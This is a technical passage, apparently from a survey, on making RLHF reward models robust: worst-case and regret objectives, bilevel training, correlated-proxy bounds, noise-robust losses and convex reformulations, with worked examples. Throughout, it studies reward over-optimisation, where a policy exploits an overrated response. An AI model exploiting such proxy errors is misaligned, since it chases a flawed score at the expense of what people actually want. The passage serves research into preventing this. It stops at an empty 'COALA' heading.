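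The pessimistic objective needs only a fixed set of comparisons, but the two-sided gap includes the true value, so the learner must keep measuring that value during training. The paper is mainly about simulators, which are learned models of how an environment responds to actions. In that setting, the learner can take an action in the real environment and observe the result. Dann and colleagues show that the largest gap is at most a constant times the return of a policy that seeks out prediction errors, with a reward at each step equal to the simulator's error. They call this a duality, though the theorem gives a bound in only one direction. The bound leads to a practical loop of training a policy to find the simulator's errors, collecting real data where the policy goes, and retraining the simulator.

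Their convergence theorem concerns a related game. One player chooses a simulator P̂ and the other a distribution d over states and actions from which to collect data. The first player minimises and the second maximises

E_d[error of P̂] − τ KL(d ‖ u),

where u is a fixed prior distribution and τ > 0. The error is the Wasserstein distance between the predicted and true distributions of the next state, which is the least average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one into the other. For a fixed simulator, the best d is the prior reweighted by the exponential of error/τ, the same form as an optimal policy under a KL penalty.

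Call a player's shortfall its total loss over T rounds minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The theorem states that the averages of the two players' choices come within

(simulator player's shortfall + data player's shortfall) / T

of a saddle point, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If both shortfalls grow like √T, a hundred times as many rounds bring the averages ten times closer. The proof relies on the payoff being convex in the simulator's predicted distributions and concave in d. It does not cover the weights of a neural simulator, and it concerns this regularised game and not the original gap between values.

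All the experiments use simulators. On five control tasks whose initial data under-represented the difficult regions, the method cut prediction error in those regions by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. The baseline never received any new data, so part of this gain may come from the extra data rather than the minimax training. On the simplest task, average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076 as the simulator became more accurate in the difficult regions. A fairer comparison gave both methods a million steps in the real environment, then trained new policies entirely inside the learned simulators. Policies trained in the new method's simulators came close to the best achievable return on all four tasks, while those trained in the baseline's simulators failed on three.

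The paper argues that the same framework applies to human feedback, with the reward model in place of the simulator and human judgements supplying the measured errors, but it does not test this. The analogy is imperfect in two ways. The adversary in the proposed loop is a policy trained to maximise the learned reward, so it finds responses that the reward model overrates and avoids those it underrates. The loop therefore explores only one side of the two-sided objective. Human comparisons also reveal errors only indirectly and with noise, whereas an environment shows the next state.

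### Worst-case value and worst-case regret

A common objection to worst-case methods is that they are too cautious. If the set of plausible rewards is large, every policy that relies heavily on the reward model does badly under at least one of them, and the safest policy barely uses it. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) accept this objection to worst-case value and propose minimising worst-case regret instead. Their regret compares a policy with the best one for the same plausible reward, with no KL penalty, so a reward under which every policy does badly no longer counts against any of them.

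The method changes the reward signal during policy training and leaves the reward model as it is. For each prompt, it allows any set of scores whose absolute differences from the learned scores r̂ add up to at most a budget δ. This constraint comes from a set of reward distributions within a Wasserstein distance of δ, which reduces to the same limit for expected rewards. Limiting the plausible rewards by their correlation with the learned one instead leads to a different, non-convex objective.

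Under this budget, the worst case for a policy's value lowers the score of its most likely response by δ:

worst-case value = E_π[r̂] − δ × max_y π(y).

For regret, the worst case raises the score of a response that the policy neglects. If the score of y rises by δ, the best policy in hindsight always chooses y and earns r̂(y) + δ, while the chosen policy gains only δπ(y). So

worst-case regret = max_y { r̂(y) + δ(1 − π(y)) } − E_π[r̂].

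Suppose three responses have learned scores of 3, 1 and 0, and δ = 5. The table compares the policies each criterion selects. The last column assumes the top-scoring response is a mistake with a true reward of −1.

| Criterion | Probabilities | True reward if the scores are right | True reward if the top score is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the scores | 1, 0, 0 | 3.00 | −1.00 |
| Best worst-case value | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1.33 | 0.00 |
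| Least worst-case regret | 0.67, 0.27, 0.07 | 2.27 | −0.40 |

The worst-case-value policy ignores the scores, although they may well be informative. The regret policy still ranks the responses by score and hedges most towards the one with the next-highest score. It recovers more than half of the lost reward if the scores are right, but does worse than the worst-case-value policy if the top score is wrong. As the budget δ grows, both policies approach a uniform distribution over all possible responses. For a language model, nearly all of these would be gibberish, so δ can't be large.

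The practical algorithm builds on GRPO, a policy-gradient method that, like RLOO, compares responses to the same prompt. It adds a bonus to the learned reward, and the bonus is largest for responses with a high score but a low probability. The budget increases as the policy moves away from the reference, since the reward model is likely to be less accurate there. On a common benchmark, scored by a gold reward model, PPO peaked at 1.20 and GRPO at 1.27. The regret method raised the peak to 1.43, while optimising worst-case value reached only 0.79.

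These figures support the objection, because worst-case value did much worse than no robustness. They are weaker evidence against PET or RPO, which define the plausible rewards differently. The budget δ allows the same error on any response, however many comparisons cover it. The pessimistic objective uses the Bradley–Terry loss to penalise scores that depart from the labels, so it is cautious mainly where data are scarce.

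The regret method also ignores coverage, which is a weakness. A rare response that the reward model badly overrates earns the largest bonus because it has a high score and a low probability. In the example with responses a, b and c, the faulty proxy gives the same three scores as in the table, with c scoring highest. With δ = 5, the exact solution would raise the probability of c from 1 per cent to 67 per cent. The hedge limits how much probability the policy puts on an overrated response, but lowering that response's score requires changing the reward model.

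## Non-convex objectives that track policy regret or limit bad labels

Worst-case training guards against errors in the reward model without measuring how much harm each one does. Training the reward model to minimise the regret of the policy trained on it would be more direct. But regret depends on the unknown true reward, and it is not a convex function of the learned scores, so gradient descent may not find its minimum.

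Regret is non-convex in the scores themselves, so switching to a linear reward model does not make it convex. The Bradley–Terry loss, by contrast, becomes non-convex only when a neural network produces the scores.

### Regret with two responses

Suppose a prompt has two responses, which the reference policy produces equally often, and η = 1. The first response is truly better by 1 point, and the reward model scores it g points higher. The trained policy chooses it with probability q = σ(g), where σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)), while the best policy chooses it with probability p = σ(1) ≈ 0.73. By the regret identity, with the KL penalty counted,

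regret = KL(q ‖ p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model also prefer the first response with probability p. The expected Bradley–Terry loss exceeds its minimum by KL(p ‖ q), the same divergence with its arguments reversed.

| Learned gap g (true gap 1) | Regret | Excess Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.31 | 6.73 |
| −4 | 1.21 | 2.36 |
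| 0 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 2.11 |

Regret levels off near 0.31 as g grows, because a policy that almost always chooses the first response can hardly choose it more often. It levels off near 1.31 as g falls. A convex function that stays bounded over the whole real line must be constant, so regret can't be convex in g. The excess loss is convex and grows without limit as g rises or falls.

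This illustration covers a single case and is not a published theorem. The two formulas mirror each other only because η = 1 and the reference policy is uniform. Regret never exceeds the excess loss by more than about 8 per cent, so ordinary training would control regret well. That depends on both responses being common in the data, unlike the rare, overrated response c in the earlier example.

The slope of the regret is q(1 − q)(g − 1), and the slope of the excess loss is q − p. At g = −10 these are about −0.0005 and −0.73, so gradient descent on regret would hardly change g even though the reward model is badly wrong there. It would still move g in the right direction, since the regret's slope is zero only at g = 1.

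With more than one prompt, gradient descent on regret can get stuck at a poor local minimum. One example is a linear reward model with a single weight w and two prompts, each with two equally likely responses. The learned gap is w on the first prompt and 0.1w on the second, while the true gaps are 1 and 3, so no weight fits both. Total regret has a local minimum of 0.77 near w = 1.5 and another of 0.31 near w = 30. The Bradley–Terry loss, given equally many comparisons for each prompt, has its only minimum near w = 1.2, where total regret is also 0.77. Gradient descent on regret from there would stop at the worse minimum. The convex–concave procedure, which solves a series of convex problems, is not generally guaranteed to find the better minimum either.

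Practical methods minimise a surrogate objective in place of regret, the loss of true reward. Some surrogates bound regret, while others only tend to correlate with it.

### Differentiating through the policy

Ordinary training holds the comparisons fixed while the reward model changes. Bilevel methods take into account that the reward model determines the policy, which in turn determines the responses people compare. The upper level chooses the reward model and the lower level finds the best policy for it:

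minimise over r: average Bradley–Terry loss on pairs sampled from π_r, where π_r is the optimal policy for r.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *PARL*, describe their formulation as the first to treat RLHF as a bilevel problem. A change in the reward model's weights w affects this objective in two ways. It changes the predicted preferences on the current pairs, which ordinary training already handles, and it changes which pairs the policy produces. The second effect requires the derivative of the optimal policy's parameters θ* with respect to w. At the optimum, the gradient of the policy's value V with respect to θ is zero. Differentiating that condition gives

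dθ*/dw = −V_wθ (V_θθ)⁻¹,

where V_wθ contains the mixed second derivatives of V, and V_θθ, the Hessian, contains the second derivatives with respect to the policy's parameters. The algorithm takes several policy-gradient steps with the reward model fixed, uses the resulting policy in place of the optimal one to compute this derivative, updates the reward model once, and repeats.

For a policy with a billion parameters, the Hessian would have 10¹⁸ entries. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, call the Hessian impractical to obtain for language models, and *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) makes the same point about large networks in general.

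PARL proves that after T reward updates, the average squared gradient of the upper-level objective is at most a constant divided by T. The method therefore approaches a stationary point, where the policy is optimal for the reward model and no small change to the reward model improves the objective to first order. A much better reward model may still exist. The proof assumes bounded rewards, smooth policies, a unique optimal policy and exact derivatives.

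It also assumes the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which a policy's shortfall from the best value is at most a constant times its squared gradient. This rules out plateaus where the policy is poor but the gradient is tiny. Chakraborty and colleagues say that common types of policy satisfy the condition. *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with PARL, says that they do not. A small example supports the later paper. Suppose a policy chooses between two responses worth 1 and 0, and picks the better one with probability q = σ(θ). Its shortfall is 1 − q and its gradient is q(1 − q), so as q approaches zero, the gradient vanishes while the shortfall approaches its maximum. Adding a KL penalty restores the condition only while θ stays within a bounded range.

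### Replacing the second derivatives with a penalty

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, avoid the Hessian by letting the policy fall short of the optimum and charging for the shortfall. They minimise, over the reward model and the policy π together,

average Bradley–Terry loss on pairs from π + λ × (value of the best policy for r − value of π for r).

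With a single prompt and a KL penalty in the policy's objective, the shortfall equals (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_r). Its derivative with respect to the score of a response y is π_r(y) − π(y), which can be computed without second derivatives. The pessimistic objective's derivative has the same form, with a fixed baseline in place of π, but the shortfall is used to make the policy and the reward model consistent with each other.

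Each iteration has three steps:

1. Train a policy to be approximately optimal for the current reward model.
2. Use it to estimate the gradient of the penalty.
3. Update the reward model and π together, keeping both within their permitted ranges.

If the upper-level loss is bounded and λ is at least a constant divided by δ, solving the penalised problem to accuracy ε gives a policy whose shortfall is at most δ + ε/λ. Reducing δ tenfold therefore requires a penalty ten times as large, which means taking smaller steps. Shen and colleagues also propose a second penalty, based on the value of each action in each state, for which λ only has to grow in proportion to 1/√δ. This penalty needs a regularised policy with a separate probability for every action. The two penalties are the same when each response counts as a single action with nothing after it, as in a chatbot.

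The algorithm needs on the order of λ/ε iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors, to bring the average squared gradient of the penalised problem down to ε. Shen and colleagues prove that local and global minima of the penalised problem correspond to minima of a slightly relaxed version of the original, but they guarantee only that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, which need not be a minimum.

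Later methods weaken some of these assumptions. *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment* (Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues, 2024) estimates the upper-level gradient from sampled behaviour. It adds an entropy bonus that favours varied actions, which gives the optimal policy a known exponential form and removes the need for the Hessian. Zeng and colleagues update the policy and the reward together, without re-solving the policy problem each time. The table shows how the work grows as the target ε for the squared gradient shrinks, leaving out constants and logarithms.

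| Method | Work needed | Stationary point reached |
|---|---|---|
| PARL | 1/ε reward updates, with exact derivatives | Original bilevel problem |
| Shen and colleagues | λ/ε updates | Penalised problem |
| Thoma and colleagues | 1/ε² reward updates, with sampled gradients | Entropy-regularised problem |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed entropy bonus | 1/ε³ samples | Entropy-regularised problem |
| Zeng and colleagues, shrinking entropy bonus | 1/ε¹⁰ samples | Problem without the bonus |

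According to Zeng and colleagues, the guarantee in the last row is the first of its kind for the unregularised problem, but reducing ε tenfold multiplies the number of samples in the bound by ten billion. RLHF developers who want a KL penalty anyway have little reason to accept that sample requirement, because they are trying to solve the regularised problem.

### Accurate predictions are the wrong target

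All these rates describe how quickly a method solves the bilevel problem. It is less clear whether solving it produces a good policy, because the upper-level loss measures how well the reward model predicts preferences between the policy's own responses. The reward model also influences which responses the policy produces, so training can lower the loss by shifting the policy towards pairs of responses where the preference is easier to predict.

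The two-response example shows this bias even with unlimited data that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. If the policy produces the same response twice, the label is random and the expected loss is log 2. Only pairs with different responses allow a lower expected loss, and they are most common when the policy chooses each response half the time. The objective therefore favours a policy that still often produces the worse response. At η = 1, the loss is lowest at a learned gap of about 0.8, although the true gap is 1. At η = 5, the best learned gap falls to about 0.28, and the policy chooses the better response 80 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent under the correct reward.

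This calculation applies when the objective is differentiated in full, including the effect on sampling. Repeated rounds of RLHF create no such incentive within each fit, because they collect new comparisons from the policy and then fit the reward model to them as fixed data. Despite the bias, bilevel training need not do worse in practice, since on-policy comparisons still improve coverage. But a low value of the bilevel objective does not bound regret, and it does not always mean lower regret.

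The experiments do not establish whether PARL reduces over-optimisation. Chakraborty and colleagues tested it on simulated robots, using preferences generated from the true reward and then altered to imitate human mistakes. PARL needed up to 63 per cent fewer samples than existing methods. To check for over-optimisation, they examined a robot trained to open a door. PARL's robot opened it, while the robot trained with PEBBLE, an earlier method, got stuck. PEBBLE's failure could have come from over-optimisation or merely from slower learning.

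Shen and colleagues tested their method on three Atari games, labelling pairs of clips by the true game score. It reached higher scores than the original 2017 form of RLHF on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man, and similar final scores on Seaquest, where the older method was less stable. The comparison is useful because both methods collect labels on the policy's own behaviour. But it doesn't show whether the older method suffered from over-optimisation, because the learned reward isn't plotted beside the true score. Zeng and colleagues tested their algorithm on a small language model trained to write happy tweets, and it found a better solution than comparable methods.

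The optimal policy for a language model with a KL penalty has a closed form, which simplifies the bilevel problem. Shen and colleagues point out that substituting this form into the upper-level objective gives the DPO loss, evaluated on the policy's own responses instead of a fixed dataset.

### Choosing a reward for its effect on the policy

Wang, Lin and colleagues use the user's expected utility under the KL-penalised policy as the upper-level objective, instead of a measure of prediction, and restrict every score to between 0 and B. In their example, a language model gives a slanted answer 90 per cent of the time and a neutral one 10 per cent of the time, and the user values these at 1 and 2. Using those values as the reward at η = 1 gives an expected utility of 1.23. Scores of 0 and 3 raise it to 1.69, because the larger gap makes the policy give the neutral answer more often.

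The best reward function bounded between 0 and B provably gives B to every response whose utility exceeds a threshold and 0 to every response below it. The threshold is the expected utility of the resulting policy, which can be estimated by sampling from the original model. So a bilevel problem can have a simple exact solution even when its objective is not convex.

This method takes the learned reward as the user's utility, so only the bound B protects against errors in that reward. In the earlier three-response example, the faulty proxy scores a, b and c at 0, 1 and 3, although c is truly worth −1. At η = 2 with B = 1, both b and c receive the full score, and expected true reward is 0.85, compared with −0.05 under the original proxy. With B = 3, only c receives the full score, and expected true reward drops to −0.71. The threshold ignores the size of the overestimate, which helps when B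 is small, but a larger B concentrates all the optimisation pressure on the responses the proxy ranks highest. Wang and colleagues report that their method won or tied in over 66 per cent of comparisons on average, with GPT-4 as the judge, but these tests steered a fixed model's outputs and did not train a policy or a new reward model.

### A non-convex set of possible rewards

The set of possible true rewards can also be non-convex. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy for the worst-case reward among those with a given correlation ρ with the proxy. They rescale the proxy to P, which has mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, and allow any reward R that has the same mean and variance and whose correlation with P is ρ.

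This set is not convex, because averaging two different rewards in it gives a reward with a variance below 1. The worst case still has a closed form, which Liu and colleagues derive with Lagrange multipliers. A geometric argument is shorter. Every reward in the set has the form

R = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) U,

where U has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with P. Allowing U to have any variance up to 1 makes the set convex. The worst case stays the same, because the policy's expected reward is linear in U and so reaches its minimum where the variance is 1. That minimum is

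ρ E_π[P] − √(1 − ρ²) √(χ² − E_π[P]²),

where χ², the chi-squared divergence, is the sum of π(y)²/π_ref(y) over all responses, minus 1. It penalises large probability ratios much more heavily than KL divergence does.

If the true reward is in the set, this expression is a lower bound on the policy's improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of true reward. Unlike the bilevel prediction loss, it directly bounds the loss of true reward, but it doesn't bound regret against the best available policy.

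Rearranging the expression shows when improvement is certain. The policy's gain in proxy reward must be positive and satisfy

E_π[P]² > (1 − ρ²) χ².

In the three-response example, the faulty proxy has a correlation of 0.73 with the true reward under the reference policy. At η = 2, the left side is 6.4 and the right side is 11.2, so improvement isn't guaranteed. The lower bound is −1.02, and true reward falls by 1.02 standard deviations, from 0.48 to −0.05. The bound is exact because, with three responses, only two rewards satisfy the constraints, and the true reward is the worse of the two for this policy.

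The method trains only the policy, but the condition shows what better reward training could achieve. For a given gain in proxy reward, the largest safe χ² is proportional to 1/(1 − ρ²). Raising the correlation from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies this limit by about 9.5, so improvements that look small on familiar responses can allow much stronger optimisation. Liu and colleagues suggest building a stronger proxy with InfoRM or a similar method, then applying their policy training to it.

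A developer can't calculate ρ from the proxy alone. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. For their RLHF task, that value was 0.4. The constraints also don't limit the reward for responses that the reference policy never produces, so the worst-case reward for those responses can be arbitrarily low.

The RLHF task tested over-optimisation fairly directly, because it used a 70-million-parameter proxy and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The policy had a better worst-case return than one trained on an ensemble, and the ensemble-trained policy improved true reward only slightly over the reference policy. The first policy's true reward was competitive with that of an earlier method that also penalises distance from the reference. The team excluded trajectories the reference policy did not cover from the returns and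 reported their frequency separately. This makes the returns look better, since over-optimisation is most likely in those trajectories.

### Limiting the influence of wrong labels

Bounded losses address a different source of error. The Bradley–Terry loss for a mislabelled pair grows without limit as the model becomes more confident in the correct answer, so a few wrong labels can pull strongly on its scores. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, propose losses for which

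ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) = K

for some constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(m)), which always lies between 0 and 1. If each label is wrong with probability ε, the expected loss on a pair with correct margin m is

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m) = (1 − 2ε) ℓ(m) + εK.

As long as ε is below one half, the noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the same reward model minimises the loss with or without noise. A convex symmetric loss has to be a straight line, because symmetry makes it concave as well. Any symmetric loss with an upper bound is therefore non-convex, even when each response has its own score.

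The argument requires an error rate that does not depend on what the responses contain. Nishimori and colleagues also consider errors that depend on which response comes first, and average them by randomly swapping the order. They suggest that an annotator who always prefers one language model's answers could cause such errors. But that annotator mislabels every pair in which the favoured model's answer is worse, and swapping the order doesn't change that. The reward model could learn the favouritism as if it were a real preference.

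Their guarantee for policies is that if a reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly, the KL-penalised policy earns more true reward than the reference policy. With a symmetric loss, this follows if every pair can appear in the data and training finds the best possible reward function. The guarantee doesn't cover regret, which can increase even when true reward rises, as the two-response example shows. The expected sigmoid loss there is p − (2p − 1)σ(g), which keeps falling as g grows, so full training pushes the learned gap to infinity even without label noise. The policy then always chooses the better response, and true reward rises from 0.5 to 1 (counting the worse response as 0). But with the KL penalty counted, its regret is 0.31, worse than the reference policy's 0.12. Training with the Bradley–Terry loss would recover the correct gap and give a policy with no regret.

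Bounded losses also discount correct labels that expose errors in the reward model, and this drawback matters more for over-optimisation. During training, these labels look the same as wrong ones, since both contradict a confident prediction. In the three-response example, suppose an annotator correctly prefers b to the overrated response c. The faulty proxy's margin is −2, where the slope of the loss has magnitude 0.88 for Bradley–Terry but only 0.10 for the sigmoid loss. For a correct preference of a over c, the margin is −3 and the magnitudes are 0.95 and 0.05. The sigmoid loss weakens these corrections by factors of 8 and 21, with the greatest reduction where the overestimate is largest. Comparisons with overrated responses are already rare, so discounting them could make over-optimisation worse.

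*Provably Robust DPO* (2024) corrects for label noise without a cap, and its correction extends to reward models. If ε is known, the corrected Bradley–Terry loss is

[(1 − ε) log(1 + exp(−m)) − ε log(1 + exp(m))] / (1 − 2ε),

which simplifies to the ordinary loss minus εm/(1 − 2ε). Subtracting a multiple of m keeps the loss convex, and the correction is exact on average. For a pair compared only once, however, the loss now falls without limit as the margin grows, which makes the problem of endless margins worse.

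Another option is to train on a convex loss that bounds a non-convex one from above. The ramp loss is 1 when the margin m is zero or less, then falls linearly to 0 at a chosen target t and stays there. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proves that the ramp loss never exceeds log(1 + exp(t − m))/log 2, a shifted and rescaled Bradley–Terry loss. Minimising this convex loss therefore limits the number of misranked pairs in the data and avoids the ramp's plateaus. However, a few misranked pairs can still cause large regret if the policy finds them.

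Experiments with robust losses have had mixed results. One such loss is the mean absolute error between the label and the predicted probability, which equals the sigmoid loss when the label is positive. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) compared it with the Bradley–Terry loss on four simulated robot tasks, using preference labels from a vision-language model, and found similar performance. The paper suggests this is because the labelling model tended to favour the second image instead of making random errors. *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) had more success with generalised cross-entropy, (1 − P^k)/k, where P is the predicted probability of the label and k is between 0 and 1. This loss approaches the Bradley–Terry loss as k approaches 0 and equals the sigmoid loss at k = 1. Using it doubled the effectiveness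 of a system that learns people's valuations from comparisons made by a language model, but that system does not train a policy against the learned values.

Neither experiment shows whether a bounded loss delays over-optimisation. A direct test would train reward models with bounded and ordinary losses on the same noisy comparisons, then track a gold reward model's score as optimisation pressure increases. The data Coste and colleagues used for their ensembles, with a quarter of the labels flipped, would suit this test. The test would also need some consistent labelling errors, such as a preference for longer answers, because bounded losses handle random flips best. We know of no such test, although one may exist.

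## Solving the training problem as a series of convex problems

Gradient descent on a non-convex objective can stop at a poor solution. An alternative is to construct a convex function that lies above the objective and touches it at the current solution, minimise that function, and repeat from the new solution. Each convex problem can be solved reliably, but the series may still end at a poor reward model. For some small networks, a single convex problem has the same minimum as the original problem.

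### The convex–concave procedure

Many non-convex losses are the difference between two convex functions, F(x) = f(x) − g(x), where x stands for the parameters. The convex–concave procedure, which dates from 2003, starts from some x₀ and repeats two steps:

1. Replace g with its tangent at the current solution, ĝ(x) = g(x_k) + ∇g(x_k)·(x − x_k).
2. Minimise f(x) − ĝ(x) and call the result x_{k+1}. This problem is convex because ĝ is linear.

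Lipp and Boyd (2015), in *Variations and extension of the convex–concave procedure*, give a short proof that the loss never rises. A convex function never falls below its tangent, so f − ĝ never falls below F, and the two are equal at x_k. Therefore

F(x_{k+1}) ≤ f(x_{k+1}) − ĝ(x_{k+1}) ≤ f(x_k) − ĝ(x_k) = F(x_k).

The middle inequality holds because x_{k+1} minimises f − ĝ. The bound is valid everywhere, so there is no step size to tune.

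At each new solution, the gradient of f equals the gradient of g at the previous one. If the solutions converge, the two gradients are equal at the limit, so the gradient of F is zero there. The limit is therefore a stationary point, but not necessarily a global optimum or even a local one. Lipp and Boyd give the example of x⁴ − x², which has its lowest value, −0.25, at x = ±0.71. Starting from 1, the procedure moves to 0.79, 0.73 and 0.72, and approaches 0.71. Starting from 0, it stays at 0, a local maximum of the original function, because the tangent to x² is flat there and x⁴ has its minimum at 0. The usual precaution is to try several starting points and keep the best result.

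*CCCP is Frank-Wolfe in disguise* (Yurtsever and Sra, 2022) shows that the procedure is a special case of the much older Frank-Wolfe algorithm, and uses this to derive a guaranteed convergence rate. The gap at x_k is the most by which the next convex problem can lower f − ĝ. The proof above shows that F falls by at least this gap at each step. Since F can't fall by more than F(x₁) − F* in total, where F* is its lowest value, at least one of the first k gaps is no larger than (F(x₁) − F*)/k. If the gap at x_k is zero, x_k is a stationary point when g is differentiable, but not always when g has a kink.

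Ordinary gradient descent already solves a series of convex problems, so doing this is no advantage in itself. If the curvature of F never exceeds L, then f = (L/2)‖x‖² and g = (L/2)‖x‖² − F are both convex, and the second step gives x_{k+1} = x_k − ∇F(x_k)/L. *Tight convergence rates for the difference-of-convex algorithm (DCA) and proximal gradient descent* (Rotaru, Glineur and Patrinos, 2025) lists a more general form of gradient descent as an instance of the procedure. The procedure can improve on gradient descent when f keeps much of the loss's shape. Such a split is easy to find when the loss depends on the margins of a linear reward model, but hard for a deep network.

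### A Bradley–Terry loss capped at 2

A cap on the Bradley–Terry loss limits the influence of mislabelled pairs. Write ℓ(m) = log(1 + exp(−m)) for the ordinary loss. The capped loss is

min(ℓ(m), 2) = ℓ(m) − max(ℓ(m) − 2, 0).

Both functions on the right are convex in the margin, so they are also convex in the weights of a linear reward model. The cap takes effect at margins below −1.85, where the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of less than 13.5 per cent.

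For a pair with a margin of −3, the ordinary loss is 3.05 and its gradient is −0.953. The second function has a value of 1.05 and the same gradient, since subtracting 2 doesn't change the slope. Replacing it with its tangent turns the pair's term in the convex problem into

ℓ(m) + 0.953(m + 3) − 1.05.

At m = −3 the gradient of this term is −0.953 + 0.953 = 0, so the pair no longer pushes its margin up.

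| Current margin | Ordinary loss | Ordinary gradient | Capped loss | Gradient after linearisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 | 0.31 | −0.27 |
| −1 | 1.31 | −0.73 | 1.31 | −0.73 |
| −2 | 2.13 | −0.88 | 2.00 | 0 |
| −3 | 3.05 | −0.95 | 2.00 | 0 |

The linearised pair still affects the solution, because its term is lowest at m = −3 and rises on both sides. If other comparisons moved the margin to 0, the term would rise from 2 to 2.50, even though the capped loss would fall to 0.69. A simpler and tighter bound for a capped pair is the constant 2. It never falls below the capped loss and equals it at the current solution, so the same proof applies. Each round then fits the ordinary loss to the pairs whose loss is below 2 and ignores the rest. An ignored pair returns to the fit if its margin rises enough to bring its loss below 2.

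Capped losses have a long history in classification. In *Trading Convexity for Scalability*, Collobert, Sinz and colleagues (2006) applied the convex–concave procedure to support vector machines, classifiers whose solution depends only on certain training examples, called support vectors. Misclassified examples are normally support vectors, but with the new method they were not, and training became faster. In a related article, they define the ramp loss, a clipped version of the standard loss for these machines. In *Robust penalized logistic regression with truncated loss functions*, Park and Liu (2011) truncated the loss of logistic regression, which has the same form as the Bradley–Terry loss. No one appears to have published a reward model trained on a capped Bradley–Terry loss with this procedure.

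Like other bounded losses, a capped loss can discard correct labels as well as wrong ones. Suppose annotators compare two responses ten times and prefer the first nine times. Minimising the ordinary loss gives a score gap of log 9, about 2.2. At that gap the dissenting label has a loss of 2.30, above the cap. The convex–concave procedure then widens the gap to 4.6, 6.9 and 9.2 over the next three rounds, and the gap keeps growing without limit. The dissenting label may be a genuine minority opinion, and under the ordinary loss, such labels keep the gap finite.

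The three-response example shows a more dangerous case. The faulty proxy scores a, b and c at 0, 1 and 3. Suppose a developer continues training it on 100 comparisons of a with b, of which b wins 73, and on two correct labels, b over c and a over c, that expose the error. The margins of those two labels are −2 and −3, so the cap removes both gradients. The gap between a and b already fits the 100 comparisons. The current scores therefore solve the next convex problem, and training stops with c still at 3. Lowering c's score to its true value of −1 would reduce the capped loss on the two labels from 4 to 0.44, but the procedure can't reach that value from the faulty scores.

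Starting with equal scores avoids this problem. Every pair then has a loss of 0.69, so the first round is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, which places c below the other two. But if the model scores responses by features they share, the ordinary fit may overrate c because c resembles responses that annotators like. The second round would then drop the two labels that rank c below the others.

Ratings of how strongly annotators prefer one response could help separate the two kinds of label. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) observes that annotation errors are more common among slight preferences than strong ones, and recommends scaling the Bradley–Terry loss by the strength of the preference. This raises the loss for a strong preference with a margin of −3 from 3.05 to 9.15. A developer who wanted a cap could apply it only to slight preferences, so that a strong preference against an overrated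 response would keep its full effect.

### A two-layer network as one convex problem

A linear reward model on fixed features has a convex Bradley–Terry loss. Adding a hidden layer of ReLU units makes the loss non-convex, because the network then multiplies trainable weights together. Each unit outputs max(0, u·x) for features x and weights u, and the network multiplies this output by a second weight α before summing over the units. The earlier example had the same problem because its margin was a product of two numbers. Training that product p directly would have given the convex loss log(1 + exp(−p)).

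In 2020, Pilanci and Ergen found a way to do this for the whole network. Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, summarise the method, which has four steps:

1. Put the features of the n training examples into the rows of a matrix X. A unit is on for some examples and off for others. Record this pattern as a diagonal matrix D of ones and zeros, so that the unit's outputs are DXu.
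2. Hold the pattern fixed. The unit's contribution, DXuα, is now linear in the product v = uα. Units with negative α get a separate vector, w.
3. Require that each vector actually produce its pattern, (2D − I)Xv ≥ 0. This is a set of linear inequalities.
4. Replace the penalty on squared weights, (β/2)(‖u‖² + α²), with β‖v‖. The two are equal when u and α have the same size, which is the cheapest way to split v between them.

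The resulting problem is to minimise

loss(Σ D_i X(v_i − w_i), labels) + β Σ (‖v_i‖ + ‖w_i‖)

under those inequalities. It is convex whenever the loss is convex in the network's outputs, and with n + 1 or more hidden units the network has the same minimum.

The obstacle is the number of patterns, which can grow like r(n/r)^r, where n is the number of examples and r is the rank of X. For 1,000 examples and a rank of 10, this is 10²¹. In practice, researchers sample a manageable number of patterns. According to results that Feng and Pilanci cite, the sampled problem has the same solution as the full one under mild conditions, and the difference is negligible otherwise.

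The Bradley–Terry loss and the pessimistic objective are both convex in the scores, so either could in principle serve as the loss. Worst-case training could then reach a global optimum for a small ReLU network as well as for a linear model. The policy would have to choose from a fixed list of responses included in X, because the scores of other responses are not linear in v and w.

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) can solve the convex problem at a realistic size. It gives the data fit, the penalty and the inequalities separate copies of the variables, then brings the copies into agreement. Each iteration has three parts:

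1. Update the first copy by solving a least-squares problem.
2. Shrink each vector in the second copy towards zero, setting short ones exactly to zero, and replace any negative slack in the inequalities with zero.
3. Add the remaining disagreement between the copies to a running correction, which enters the next least-squares problem.

After k iterations, the average solution's error is at most on the order of 1/k, both in the objective and in how much the copies disagree.

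### COALA

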